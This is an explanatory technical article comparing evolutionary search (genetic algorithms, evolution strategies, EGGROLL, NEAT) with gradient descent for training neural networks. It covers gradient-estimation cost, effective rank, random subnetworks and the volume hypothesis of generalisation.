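# Evolutionary search as an alternative to gradient descent for training neural networks, and how its speed compares with biological evolution

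## What does it mean to train a neural network by evolution?

Training a neural network means choosing the numbers inside it so that it does some task well. Nearly everyone who trains a large network does this by gradient descent, which uses calculus to work out how to adjust each number. Evolutionary search instead changes the numbers at random, scores the results and keeps what works, roughly as natural selection did with animal brains. Engineers care about the comparison because, for some tasks, calculus can't show how to adjust the numbers. Forecasters care about it because natural selection produced human intelligence slowly, and a computer can run a similar process much faster.

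### Weights, error and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a *weight*, adds up the products and applies a fixed curve to the sum. The result goes to the units in the next layer. A network that labels photographs takes in the brightness of each pixel and outputs a probability for each label. Training usually changes only the weights and leaves the wiring fixed. A small network may have a few hundred weights, while a large language model may have hundreds of billions or more.

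The *error*, or *loss*, is a single number measuring how far the network's outputs are from the right ones, averaged over the training data. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 30% for a picture of a cat, its error on that picture is large. If it gives 99%, the error is close to zero. Training is a search for weights that make the error small. The real aim is a network that *generalises*, meaning that it also does well on examples outside the training data, and low training error is only a stand-in for that.

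*Gradient descent* repeatedly shifts all the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error. This requires the derivative of the error with respect to each weight, which is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, and *backpropagation* computes it in one backward pass through the network.

A toy network with two weights shows how backpropagation works. The input is 1, the first weight multiplies it by 2 and the second multiplies the result by 3, so the output is 6. If the right answer is 5 and the error is the square of the difference, the error is 1. Backpropagation starts at the output, where the error grows at a rate of 2 per unit of output. Raising the second weight raises the output at a rate of 2 (the value that reaches it), so its derivative is 2 × 2 = 4. Raising the first weight raises the output at a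 rate of 3, so its derivative is 2 × 3 = 6. Moving each weight against its derivative by a hundredth of that amount changes the weights to 1.94 and 2.96. The output drops to about 5.74 and the error to about 0.55. Both derivatives use the error's rate of 2, which was calculated once at the output. In a deep network, the backward pass reuses results in this way layer by layer, so a single pass gives the derivatives for every weight. But each step between the weights and the error must have a usable derivative.

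### Variation, scoring and selection

*Evolutionary search* is any method that improves neural networks by randomly varying them, scoring the variants and selecting among them, without computing derivatives through the network. A variant's score is called its *fitness*. (In biology, fitness means expected reproductive success.) Because the search needs only these scores, it can work on tasks where the only feedback is that a game ended in a loss or a simulated robot fell over. Mathematicians class it as a *zeroth-order method*, an optimiser that uses values of the objective but not its derivatives.

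Two families of evolutionary search matter most for neural networks. In both, the *population size* is the number of variants scored before each update, whereas in biology it is the number of individuals. With a population size of 1,000, a *genetic algorithm* holds 1,000 different networks, keeps perhaps the best 20, and fills the next generation with mutated copies of those. Some versions also recombine networks, so that a child gets part of its weights from one parent and the rest from another.

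An *evolution strategy* (ES), as the term is now usually used for neural networks, keeps a single set of weights. It makes, say, 1,000 copies, adds small random numbers to the weights of each, scores them all, and then moves the original weights in the direction of the changes that scored well. The term used to be broader and included methods that simply bred from the best few networks. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) explain that the newer kind of ES improves the average score of networks randomly scattered around the current one, which smooths out sudden steps in the score. They also compare it to finite differences, a method that estimates a slope by taking a small step and measuring how much the value changes. An ES therefore produces a noisy estimate of the gradient, while backpropagation computes the gradient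 directly.

### A hidden string of 100 bits

A guessing game illustrates the difference between these methods. Someone hides a string of 100 bits, each a 0 or a 1. A player guesses strings of the same length and, after each guess, receives a score equal to the number of positions that match. The goal is to find the hidden string.

The crudest approach is *guess and check*. To train a network this way, we draw complete sets of weights at random until one fits the training data. In the string game, we draw complete strings at random until one scores 100. There are 2^100 possible strings, so this takes 2^100 tries on average, or about 1.27 × 10^30. At a billion tries per second, that would take about 40 trillion years.

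Mutation with selection needs about a thousand tries. The simplest version keeps one string, copies it, flips each bit of the copy with a probability of 1 in 100, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original. One can work out the cost by adding up the waiting time at each score, a technique that Doerr and Kötzing (2021), in *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy*, trace to the computer scientist Ingo Wegener:

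1. Pick one particular wrong bit. The chance that a mutation flips it and leaves the other 99 alone is 1/100 × 0.99^99, or about 1 in 270.
2. With k wrong bits left, any of the k will do. The chance of an improvement is then at least k in 270, and the average wait is at most 270/k tries.
3. Adding up the waits from k = 100 down to k = 1 gives at most 270 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), which is about 1,400.

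For a string of n bits, the 270 becomes roughly 2.72 × n, and the sum in brackets is close to the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58, so the number of tries grows in proportion to n log n. The estimate of 1,400 is too high, because a random string starts with about half its bits right and a lucky mutation sometimes fixes two at once. Hsien-Kuei Hwang and colleagues derived a much more exact formula in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014), which gives about 1,070 tries for 100 bits. In *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), Carvalho Pinto and Doerr played the game 100 times with 500 bits and needed 7,569 tries on average, close to the formula's prediction of about 7,510.

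More than half of the thousand tries go on the last five bits, because by then nearly every mutation either changes nothing or breaks something that was already right. *Playing Mastermind With Constant-Size Memory* (2011) calls this a coupon-collector effect, after the way a person completing a set of cards gets many duplicates before the last one arrives. Even so, going from 100 bits to 200 only raises the number of tries from about 1,070 to about 2,500 for the evolutionary search, while it squares the number for guessing, to about 10^60.

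A player who has a formula for the score can use calculus to find the hidden string in one pass. If each submitted bit can take any value between 0 and 1, and its contribution to the score rises linearly from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right), then the derivative of the score with respect to that bit is +1 if the hidden bit is a 1 and −1 if it is a 0. One backward pass gives all 100 derivatives, and their signs reveal the hidden string. People training neural networks often have such a formula, because they know the network, the data and how the error is calculated. A player who sees only the score has nothing to differentiate. The closest substitute is to flip each bit in turn and check whether the score goes up, which takes about 100 tries.

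Selection is faster than guess and check because it can keep a string with 60 of its 100 bits right, which guess and check would discard. The gradient is faster still because it gives separate information about each bit, while selection uses only one total score for all 100.

### What the game leaves out

How much selection helps depends heavily on how much partial credit the score gives. If the score counts only the correct bits before the first mistake, the same algorithm needs about 8,600 tries for 100 bits. If the score is 1 for the exact string and 0 for everything else, all wrong strings score the same, so selection can't favor one over another. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) reviews the proof that no method can then beat trying the strings one after another, which takes about 6 × 10^29 tries on average.

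A score can also be misleading. Suppose it drops sharply for any string with one or two wrong bits. The search then gets stuck at three wrong bits and has to flip all three at once, which takes about 2.7 million tries. Doerr and Kötzing prove that a run has almost no chance of avoiding such a jump. Calculus doesn't help either, because the slope near the point where the search gets stuck leads away from the answer.

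The game also makes gradients look more effective than they are in real training. Each bit contributes to the score independently, so its derivative stays correct however far the bit has to move. The weights of a network, however, affect one another's derivatives. In the toy network above, the derivative for the first weight depended on the value of the second, and both derivatives were out of date after one small step. Real training therefore takes a great many small steps, and the gradient has to be recalculated for each one.

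Other methods that use only scores can need far fewer tries than evolutionary search. A score between 0 and 100 carries at most 6.7 bits of information, so by Doerr's argument even a perfect player needs at least 15 tries. For long strings, Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in the 1960s that roughly 2n/log₂ n random submissions are enough to deduce the answer, a formula that gives 30 when n is 100. Mutation with selection needs more partly because it uses each score only to decide whether the copy is at least as good, and discards the rest of the information. *Reducing the Arity in Unbiased Black-Box Complexity* (2012) reports a proof by Per Kristian Lehre and Carsten Witt that every method relying on unbiased mutation of single strings needs on the order of n log n tries, so better tuning can't close the gap.

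The game has exactly one right answer, which is probably its biggest difference from a real network. Modern networks are usually *overparameterised*, meaning they have many more weights than they need to fit their training data, and a huge number of different weight settings fit equally well. If only 20 of the 100 bits affected the score, one string in 2^20 would be perfect, and guess and check would need about a million tries instead of 10^30. It takes experiments to find out whether anything like this happens in real networks, and whether the settings that fit also generalise.

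Developers train large models in stages. *Pretraining* is the first, general training on a very large body of data, and *post-training* later adapts the model to particular tasks, such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems. Evolutionary search could in principle replace gradient descent in either stage. In pretraining, it would start from random weights and have to find everything itself. In post-training, it only has to improve weights that gradient descent has already trained, so success there is weak evidence that it could also do pretraining.

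### Early history

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies in Germany in the 1960s and 1970s, at first for engineering problems, and John Holland introduced genetic algorithms in the United States in the 1970s. Backpropagation became widely known among neural network researchers in 1986, through a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. In 1989, David Montana and Lawrence Davis published a method for training networks with genetic algorithms as an alternative. A small field later called neuroevolution developed in the 1990s, with some groups evolving only the weights and others the wiring as well. Xin Yao and Yong Liu's EPNet of 1997 combined evolution with backpropagation, which suggests that the two approaches were never entirely separate. But backpropagation kept working as networks grew, and by the time deep learning took off in the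 2010s it was the default almost everywhere. Interest in evolution revived in 2017, when Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained game-playing networks with an evolution strategy, and Stanley, Clune and colleagues at Uber did so with a plain genetic algorithm (*Deep Neuroevolution*, 2017).

### The questions at stake

Three questions have sustained interest in the subject since then. The first and most direct is whether evolution can train useful networks at an affordable price. The second is how much faster the process runs in a computer than in nature, where one round of variation and selection takes a generation of animals. The third is what a large difference in speed would imply for the pace of AI. The hidden string example gives some reason for caution here, because a thousand tries were plenty under one scoring rule and far too few under another, with the same computer speed. A digital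 search that runs many times faster than natural selection may therefore not surpass human beings soon, even though natural selection produced them blindly and slowly.

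## How much more does evolutionary search cost than gradient descent?

An evolution strategy uses scores to estimate the derivatives that backpropagation computes directly, so the compute it needs depends mainly on how many variants it must score to get a useful estimate. In the worst case, that number grows in proportion to the number of weights, which would make the method unworkable for a large language model. In some experiments the extra compute was much smaller, and there is a plausible explanation that nobody has fully tested.

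### Estimating a gradient from scores

Suppose a network has d weights, written as a list μ, and f(μ) is its fitness. An ES updates the weights in four steps:

1. Draw a list v of d independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Score the network with weights μ + σv, where σ is a small number that sets the size of the noise.
3. Do this N times, multiply each v by its score, average the results and divide by σ.
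4. Move μ a short way in the resulting direction.

Close to μ, the fitness is nearly a straight-line function of the weights, so the score in step 2 is about f(μ) + σ(g·v), where g is the gradient and g·v is the sum g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … over all the weights. Step 3 multiplies this score by v and averages. The f(μ) part averages to zero because each entry of v is as likely to be negative as positive. In the other part, the entry for weight i is σvᵢ(g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + …). Products of two different entries of v also average to zero, while vᵢ² averages to 1, which leaves σgᵢ. Dividing by σ gives gᵢ, the derivative for weight i.

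Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, write the average as the exact gradient of the smoothed fitness that Salimans and colleagues described. This holds even if σ is too large for the straight-line approximation.

In the toy network with weights 2 and 3, the error was 1 and backpropagation gave derivatives of 6 and 4. To estimate these derivatives by evolutionary search, suppose for simplicity that the noise moves each weight up or down by exactly 0.01. Each perturbation is scored together with its mirror image, as in many implementations, so that the unperturbed score cancels out. Raising both weights gives an error of about 1.103 and lowering both gives 0.903, so the slope in the direction (1, 1) is 10. Raising the first and lowering the second gives 1.020 and the reverse gives 0.980, so the slope in the direction (1, −1) is 2. Multiplying each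 direction by its slope gives (10, 10) and (2, −2), and their average is the gradient, (6, 4). Neither pair alone gives the gradient, so this network needs two pairs for its two weights, and a network with a billion weights may need something like a billion pairs.

### Mutation and selection also follow the gradient

Evolutionary search can follow the gradient without averaging or a population. Suppose we repeatedly add Gaussian noise of size σ to all the weights of a single network, keeping each mutant only if its error is no higher. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that as the mutations shrink, this process becomes gradient descent plus random noise. The weights drift straight downhill by σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, per mutation, however steep the slope is. If we also accept some harmful mutations, with probability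 e^(−βΔ), where Δ is the rise in error and β sets how strict the selection is, the average motion is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The learning rate is the number that multiplies the gradient at each step.

This result describes the average over many runs, and a single run is extremely noisy. A mutation that changes d weights has a length of about σ√d. For a billion weights, that length is about 31,600σ, while the average downhill drift is 0.4σ.

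Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, proved a related result for searches that score many random perturbations separately and keep the best one. On average, the chosen step converges to the step of stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on a random sample of the data) as the number of perturbations goes to infinity and the step size goes to zero. Uber's 2017 genetic algorithm is one of these searches, but evolution strategies are not, because they combine many scores into one update.

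Kucharavy and colleagues also give a formula for the chance that a random perturbation points within a given angle of the gradient. With just 100 weights and an angle of 45 degrees, the chance is about 7 in 10^17. An evolutionary search therefore can't practically rely on mutations that point roughly along the gradient, and has to use ones that are nearly perpendicular to it.

### The price of an accurate estimate

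The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is a convenient measure of accuracy. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate the error of an ES that scores N perturbations, each with its mirror image, where the fitness is locally a straight-line function. The expected squared error is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient. Nearly all of this error is perpendicular to the gradient, so the squared cosine is about 1/(1 + (d + 1)/N), which simplifies to

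N / (N + d + 1).

With a billion weights and a million perturbations, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.001. The cosine is therefore about 0.03 and the angle about 88 degrees, so the two are nearly perpendicular.

If the step has a fixed, very short length, a cosine of 0.03 means the error falls 3% as much as it would with the exact gradient. But training uses steps long enough for the curvature of the error to matter, so the sideways movement also raises the error. If the error curves equally in all directions, the most progress one step can make is proportional to the squared cosine, which is 0.1% of the progress with the exact gradient. The table applies this to a network with a billion weights.

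| Perturbations per step | Cosine with the gradient | Best progress per step, relative to the exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | one billionth |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | one millionth |
| 1 million | 0.03 | one thousandth |
| 1 billion | 0.71 | one half |

Matching one exact gradient step therefore takes about a thousand steps of a million perturbations each, or about one perturbation per weight in total. That is no better than changing each weight separately and measuring the effect. According to Frye (2022), *Unfavorable SNR in Forward Gradients*, a backward pass takes two to four times as much computation as a forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). Backpropagation would therefore need the equivalent of about five forward passes, compared with two billion for the ES.

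Keeping only the best mutant would be far worse than averaging them all. In a space of a billion dimensions, the best of a million random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.00015 with the gradient, about 200 times smaller than averaging all million gives. Selection wasted information in the same way in the bit-string game.

The formula has matched experiments well where researchers could check it. Kaya and Hashemi perturbed small blocks of 256 weights inside Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion weights, and compared the average of 8,192 mirrored perturbations with the gradient from backpropagation. The cosines were between 0.980 and 0.984, and the formula gives 0.981 to 0.984 after a small correction for the type of noise they used. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) reports a broader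 test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The researchers measured how well the gradients from ES and stochastic gradient descent agreed, and built a gradient-based imitation of ES that accurately predicted its performance at different population sizes. On that task, at least, one can treat ES as gradient descent with a known amount of noise.

### Why the penalty can be smaller

A sideways movement raises the error only if the error curves in that direction. In the worst case, it curves in every sideways direction. But if the error surface is shaped like a long gutter, an optimiser can move a long way along the gutter without raising the error.

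The *effective rank* measures the number of directions in which the error curves appreciably. It is the sum of the error's curvatures in all directions, divided by the curvature in the sharpest one. (The curvatures come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error.) If the error curves equally in 200 directions and is flat in all the others, the effective rank is 200, whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion.

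Malladi and colleagues used this idea in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) to explain the success of MeZO, a method that scores just one perturbation and its mirror image per update. The standard analysis predicts that MeZO should be slower than gradient descent by a factor of d, which would be billions. They proved that the slowdown depends on the effective rank r instead, provided r stays low near the current weights. The result extends easily to N perturbations if the error has constant curvature. The slowdown, relative to the progress that gradient descent can guarantee, is then at most about (N + r + 1)/N, with r taking the place of d. For an effective rank of 200, that is at most a factor of about 200 with one perturbation per step and 1.2 with a thousand.

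The argument's weak point is its assumption of a low effective rank, which Malladi and colleagues didn't measure because doing so in a large language model takes too much computation. Their evidence for it is indirect but fairly good. MeZO quickly fine-tuned models with billions of weights, and tuning far fewer parameters didn't make it much faster, though it should have if d determined its speed. Earlier researchers had also found that fine-tuning can succeed within a subspace of fewer than 200 dimensions.

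All of this evidence comes from models that gradient descent had already trained. Sarkar and colleagues found that in pretraining, a population of 2, roughly what MeZO uses, did much worse than large populations. The low effective rank may therefore result from pretraining, and a search that starts from random weights might not benefit from it.

Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*, give a different reason for doubting the worst case. They want to train analog chips, on which backpropagation is hard to build, so they tested perturbation on networks of up to about a million weights. The time needed to estimate the gradient accurately grew in proportion to the number of weights, as expected, but the time needed to reach a given accuracy on the task didn't, and often fell as the networks grew. A rough gradient estimate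 that is right on average can evidently be good enough, because the errors of successive steps partly cancel.

Each evaluation also takes less computation than a step of backpropagation, by the factor of two to four mentioned above, because there is no backward pass. Backpropagation also has to store every layer's outputs until the backward pass uses them, which can take up a lot of memory. An ES can discard each layer's outputs as soon as the next layer has used them, which leaves room to run more variants at once.

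With a method that Salimans and colleagues used in 2017, the computers also send each other much less data. Computers generate "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If every computer knows the others' seeds, each one only has to send out its score, and all of them can then regenerate the perturbations and calculate the same update. Sarkar and colleagues reduce the result of each mirrored pair to +1, 0 or −1 and pack five results into a byte, so a million variants produce about 100 kilobytes. A gradient for a billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 2 gigabytes.

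These savings help, but no plausible saving per evaluation would make up for a factor of a billion. Evolution at this scale is practical only if the effective rank is low or rough gradients are good enough.

### EGGROLL

Even evaluations that needed little computation used hardware inefficiently. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 1,000 trillion operations per second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. To run at full speed, it has to do about 300 operations for each byte it reads. Ordinary use of a language model reaches this ratio because the chip reads each weight once and applies it to hundreds of inputs. In a simple ES, every variant has its own full set of perturbed weights and uses each weight only once per input. The chip then does less than one operation per byte, however large the population is, and spends nearly all its time waiting for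 memory.

Sarkar and colleagues solved this with EGGROLL (Evolution Guided GeneRal Optimisation via Low-rank Learning), which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Most of a network's weights sit in large matrices, and EGGROLL gives each perturbation a simple structure that the chip can process quickly. For a matrix M with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it works as follows:

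1. Each worker draws two lists of 8,192 random numbers, a and b, and changes the weight in row i and column j by σ × aᵢ × bⱼ. So 16,384 random numbers determine the changes to all 67 million weights. This is a rank-1 perturbation. For rank r, the worker adds up r such products and divides by √r, which keeps the average size of the changes the same.
2. The workers run their perturbed networks. For an input u, the perturbed layer has to output Mu + σa(b·u). All the variants share M, so the chip computes the Mu part for the whole population in one large, efficient multiplication. The correction for each variant takes one sum of products, b·u, and one rescaling of the list a. At this width it adds about 0.03% to the arithmetic.
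3. Each worker scores its variant and shares the score.
4. Every worker regenerates all the perturbations from the seeds, multiplies each by its score, averages them, and adds a small multiple of the result to M.

Each perturbation can change the matrix only in a very restricted way, but the update averages thousands of different perturbations, so it does not have this restriction.

In a speed test, EGGROLL ran more than a hundred times faster than the simple ES and reached 91% of the speed of running the network without training it. Sarkar and colleagues measured this on a single layer of width 8,192 on one chip, with the noise generated in advance, so a complete training run may gain less. The simple ES is also the least efficient form of ES. Earlier work on language models had avoided the memory problem by testing each perturbation on hundreds of inputs, and Sarkar and colleagues calculate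 that about 324 inputs per perturbation are enough to keep the chip busy. EGGROLL's main advantage is that every input can now have its own perturbation, so N can be hundreds of times larger at the same speed.

EGGROLL doesn't reduce the number of perturbations needed for a good estimate. Pretraining with a population of about a million used around 180 times as many GPU-hours as the backpropagation baseline.

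### How small the noise has to be

Sarkar and colleagues also worked out when an ES update becomes an ordinary gradient step. A list of d Gaussian random numbers has a length of about √d, so the perturbed network lies about σ√d from the original. As d grows, σ must shrink faster than 1/√d, or the variants end up too far away for their scores to give much information about the slope at μ. If σ shrinks that fast, the ES update converges to the gradient, provided that the fitness is smooth in some small region around the current weights (it can have jumps elsewhere), that its gradient there doesn't grow with d, and that its values don't grow too fast far away.

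If σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, the update keeps some information about how the slope changes nearby. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update grows without limit on some smooth cubic functions.

This removes one of the usual arguments for evolution. In small networks, an ES can smooth over jumps and bumps in the fitness that would mislead gradient descent. In a very large network whose noise meets the condition, the variants are too close together to smooth over much, so the ES follows the same slope as gradient descent but uses more computation. Its remaining advantages are practical, such as needing little communication between machines and being able to train networks without usable derivatives.

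The theorem describes what happens as d goes to infinity and doesn't give a safe σ for any particular model, so engineers have to find one by trial and error. When Kaya and Hashemi raised σ from 0.001 to 0.004 on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, the average reward dropped by 70% to 100%.

### The bias and variance of EGGROLL

The derivation at the start of this section used two facts about the noise: products of different entries average to zero, and squares average to 1. Both also hold for EGGROLL's noise, so its average update is exactly right when the fitness is linear. But changes in the same row share the factor aᵢ, and changes in the same column share bⱼ, so the entries are not independent. This can affect the average update when the fitness is not linear.

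Kaya and Hashemi published an analysis of this bias in September 2026. EGGROLL's average update is still exact if the fitness function is quadratic, meaning that its curvature is constant. For other smooth functions, the low rank adds an error proportional to σ²/r when σ is small, so less noise or a higher rank reduces it. The error can be serious in principle, as they showed by constructing a fitness function of a 2 × 2 matrix for which rank-1 EGGROLL pushes the weights away from a peak, while rank 2 pulls them back towards it. But that example uses σ = 1, a thousand times the value in most of their language-model experiments. In those experiments, rank 8 gave no reproducible improvement over rank 1 and made each update 12% to 25% slower.

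Low rank also adds very little random error, so EGGROLL gets almost the same accuracy from each perturbation as the simple ES. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, a rank-r perturbation raises the d + 1 in the error formula (where d is now m × n) by 2(m + n + 1)/r. With rank 1 and a width of 4,096, typical of a model with 8 billion weights, the increase is 0.098%.

They then improved EGGROLL, which scores each perturbation together with its mirror image and so takes two evaluations per direction. Their version, LOO-ROLL, scores each perturbation once and subtracts the average score of the other perturbations. It can try twice as many directions with the same number of evaluations, which cut the squared error of the estimate by about half.

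The better estimates barely helped. With equal numbers of evaluations and updates, 13 of 14 post-training comparisons showed no clear difference. LOO-ROLL did better when Kaya and Hashemi kept the number of directions the same and used the time saved for additional updates. With equal running time, it was significantly better in 11 of the 14 settings when each was tested individually. Taking more steps with a rough gradient helped more than improving the gradient without adding steps, which fits what Oripov and colleagues found on small networks. But Kaya and Hashemi kept the learning rate fixed, and a more accurate estimate might have helped more if they had used it to take larger steps.

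### Perturbing units instead of weights

The amount of computation depends on how many quantities the search perturbs, and these don't have to be the weights. *Node perturbation* adds noise to each unit's sum of weighted inputs and measures how the error changes. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, it perturbs 1,000 sums instead of a million weights.

Multiplying the derivative for a unit's sum by one of the unit's inputs then gives the derivative for the weight on that input. If raising the sum raises the error at a rate of 5, and the input is 0.2, the derivative for the weight is 5 × 0.2 = 1. On a single training example, 10,000 perturbations of the 1,000 sums would give a gradient estimate with a cosine of about 0.95 with the true gradient, compared with about 0.1 for the same number of perturbations of the million weights.

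In exchange, the calculation requires the inputs to each unit, so the search can no longer treat the network as a black box. Oripov and colleagues describe this calculation as backpropagation through a single layer. But the method needs no derivatives beyond that layer, so it still works if the rest of the network is unknown or has no usable derivatives.

The advantage of node perturbation also depends on the type of network. Some networks use the same weights many times on one example, and each use produces a separate sum to perturb. In one of the image networks that Oripov and colleagues describe, the first layer has 480 weights and 37,632 sums, so perturbing the weights takes far less computation in that layer. The whole network has about a million weights but only 132,000 sums, so perturbing the sums takes less computation overall. Language models apply the same weights to every token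 (a word or part of a word) in a text. A matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights produces 4,096 sums per token, so in a text of more than 4,096 tokens the sums outnumber the weights and node perturbation loses its advantage.

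## Do oversized networks contain useful wiring that random search can find?

A network with far more weights than it needs has an enormous number of settings that fit its training data. The hope that random search will find one rests on three claims: good settings exist, they are common, and a search can reach them with a feasible amount of computation. None of these implies the next. Good settings can exist but be rare, and even if nearly all the settings that fit the data are good, the search still has to find one among the many that don't fit.

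If good settings are common among those that fit the training data, a network that fits by luck will probably generalise. Random search can be quick only if good settings are common among all possible settings, which is a much stronger condition.

### Good networks inside random ones

The best-known evidence that oversized networks contain useful wiring is *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), by Vivek Ramanujan, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues. They gave a large image network random weights, never changed those weights, and looked only for connections to delete. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a subnetwork with 30% of the connections chose the right category about 73% of the time. That matched the accuracy of a smaller network whose weights had been trained in the usual way.

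But the search used gradient descent. Each connection had a score, the network ran with only the highest-scoring connections, and backpropagation adjusted the scores. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether random search could have found the same subnetwork.

Later in 2020, mathematicians explained why such subnetworks exist. Eran Malach and colleagues proved that a large enough random network contains a close approximation to any given smaller network, and Ankit Pensia and colleagues showed that it doesn't have to be much larger. The second proof uses sums of random numbers. Suppose a good network needs a weight of 0.37, and we have 20 random numbers between −1 and 1. These numbers have about a million subsets, and at least one subset will almost certainly add up to very nearly 0.37.

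The same arithmetic shows why good subnetworks can exist but be rare. Only about 1 subset in 2,000 comes within 0.001 of the target. If a network needs 1,000 such weights at once, the chance of getting them all right with random deletions is below 1 in 10^3,000. A search that rewards partial success can do much better. In 2024, Philipp Altmann and colleagues reported that a genetic algorithm found good subnetworks without gradients, though on small two-class tasks that are much simpler than ImageNet.

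Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) give an example from ordinary training in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. They trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits. The weights learned from all the digits also fit the 1% sample, but training on that sample alone never found weights as good. To see why, they started from each set of trained weights, moved in 500 random directions, and measured how far they could go before the error passed a threshold. The low-error region around the network trained on all the digits was much smaller. This method gives only a rough idea of how rare good weights are, because it misses any part of a region that a straight line from the trained weights can't reach, and because many small regions could add up to a large volume.

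### Evolving the wiring itself

Some researchers let evolution build a small network instead of starting with an oversized one. Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced the most influential method, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), in 2002. It begins with networks that have only input and output units. Mutations then change weights, add a connection between two units, or insert a new unit in the middle of a connection. The networks grow only as far as selection favours.

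Two problems had held back earlier attempts. The first was that combining two networks could lose a function that both had. If one parent's units do jobs A, B and C in that order, and the other's do C, B and A, a child that takes its first two units from the first parent and its last from the second gets A, B and A, and loses C. NEAT gives every new connection or unit a historical number, so that it can line up parts with a common origin before combining them. The second problem was that new wiring usually lowers fitness until its weights have had time to adjust. NEAT protects new wiring for a while by grouping similar networks into species and making them compete mainly within their own species.

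NEAT worked well on small control problems. In one test, a network had to balance two poles on a moving cart without information about their speeds. NEAT needed about 33,000 evaluations on average, while the best earlier method in Stanley and Miikkulainen's comparison needed about 169,000.

In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (2019), Adam Gaier and David Ha evolved wiring that works even when every connection has the same weight. Their search tested each network with several shared weights, such as −2, −0.5 and 1, and selected for a high average score and few connections. On a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright and keep it there, the evolved network scored 515 on average with a random shared weight and 723 with the best one. Tuning the weights individually raised the score to 932. A conventional network with a shared weight scored less than 10. On MNIST, the evolved network reached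 about 92% accuracy with the best shared weight and about 94% with individually trained weights.

So wiring alone can provide a large part of a solution. But evolution found this wiring by testing and selecting many candidates, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary oversized network contains enough such wiring for a random search to find. The tasks were also easy even in 2019, when conventional networks had long exceeded 99% accuracy on MNIST.

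### The volume hypothesis

The case that good weight settings are common rests mainly on the *volume hypothesis*, which says that among the settings that fit the training data, those that also generalise fill most of the space. The usual rival explanation for why trained networks generalise is that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is biased towards good settings. If the volume hypothesis is true, any unbiased method that fits the data should generalise about as well as SGD. If generalisation instead depends mainly on SGD's bias, an evolved network could fit the data perfectly and still do badly on new examples.

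In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested the hypothesis by guess and check in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They used LeNet, a small image network, with over 10,000 weights, and drew each weight at random between −1 and 1 until the network classified every training example correctly. There were only two classes and between 2 and 32 training examples. The network was flexible enough to fit these examples while getting all 10,000 test images wrong, yet the random solutions had test accuracy close to SGD's. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that this held only when they rescaled the weights and compared networks with similar training loss. Without that matching, SGD did much better.

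Peleg and Hein (2024) argued in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the experiment had put SGD at a disadvantage. Starting weights between −1 and 1 make the network's outputs large. Once SGD classifies the training examples correctly, the loss and gradients are tiny, so training effectively stops with some examples barely on the right side of the boundary. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which class gets the higher output.

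Peleg and Hein trained networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and collected 2,000 that fit these images with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits. With the original starting weights, the SGD networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and the guess-and-check networks 82.8%. With standard starting weights, the SGD average rose to 96.3%, so the networks that SGD finds in this setting must be rare among those that fit. The guess-and-check networks still scored far above the 50% expected from chance, so the architecture itself provides a good part of the generalisation.

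They also found that making the network wider helped SGD but not guess and check, and that making it deeper hurt both. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied width and depth mathematically in a simpler problem called matrix factorisation. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers with a simple underlying pattern (a low-rank matrix) from a few measurements, by multiplying several matrices of weights together. They proved two things about guess and check:

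- As the width grows, it gets worse, until it is no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. The entries of a very wide random product behave like independent noise, so fitting some of them gives no information about the rest.
- As the depth grows, it gets better, until it is perfect. A product of many random matrices tends to be dominated by a single simple pattern, which is the kind of answer the task calls for.

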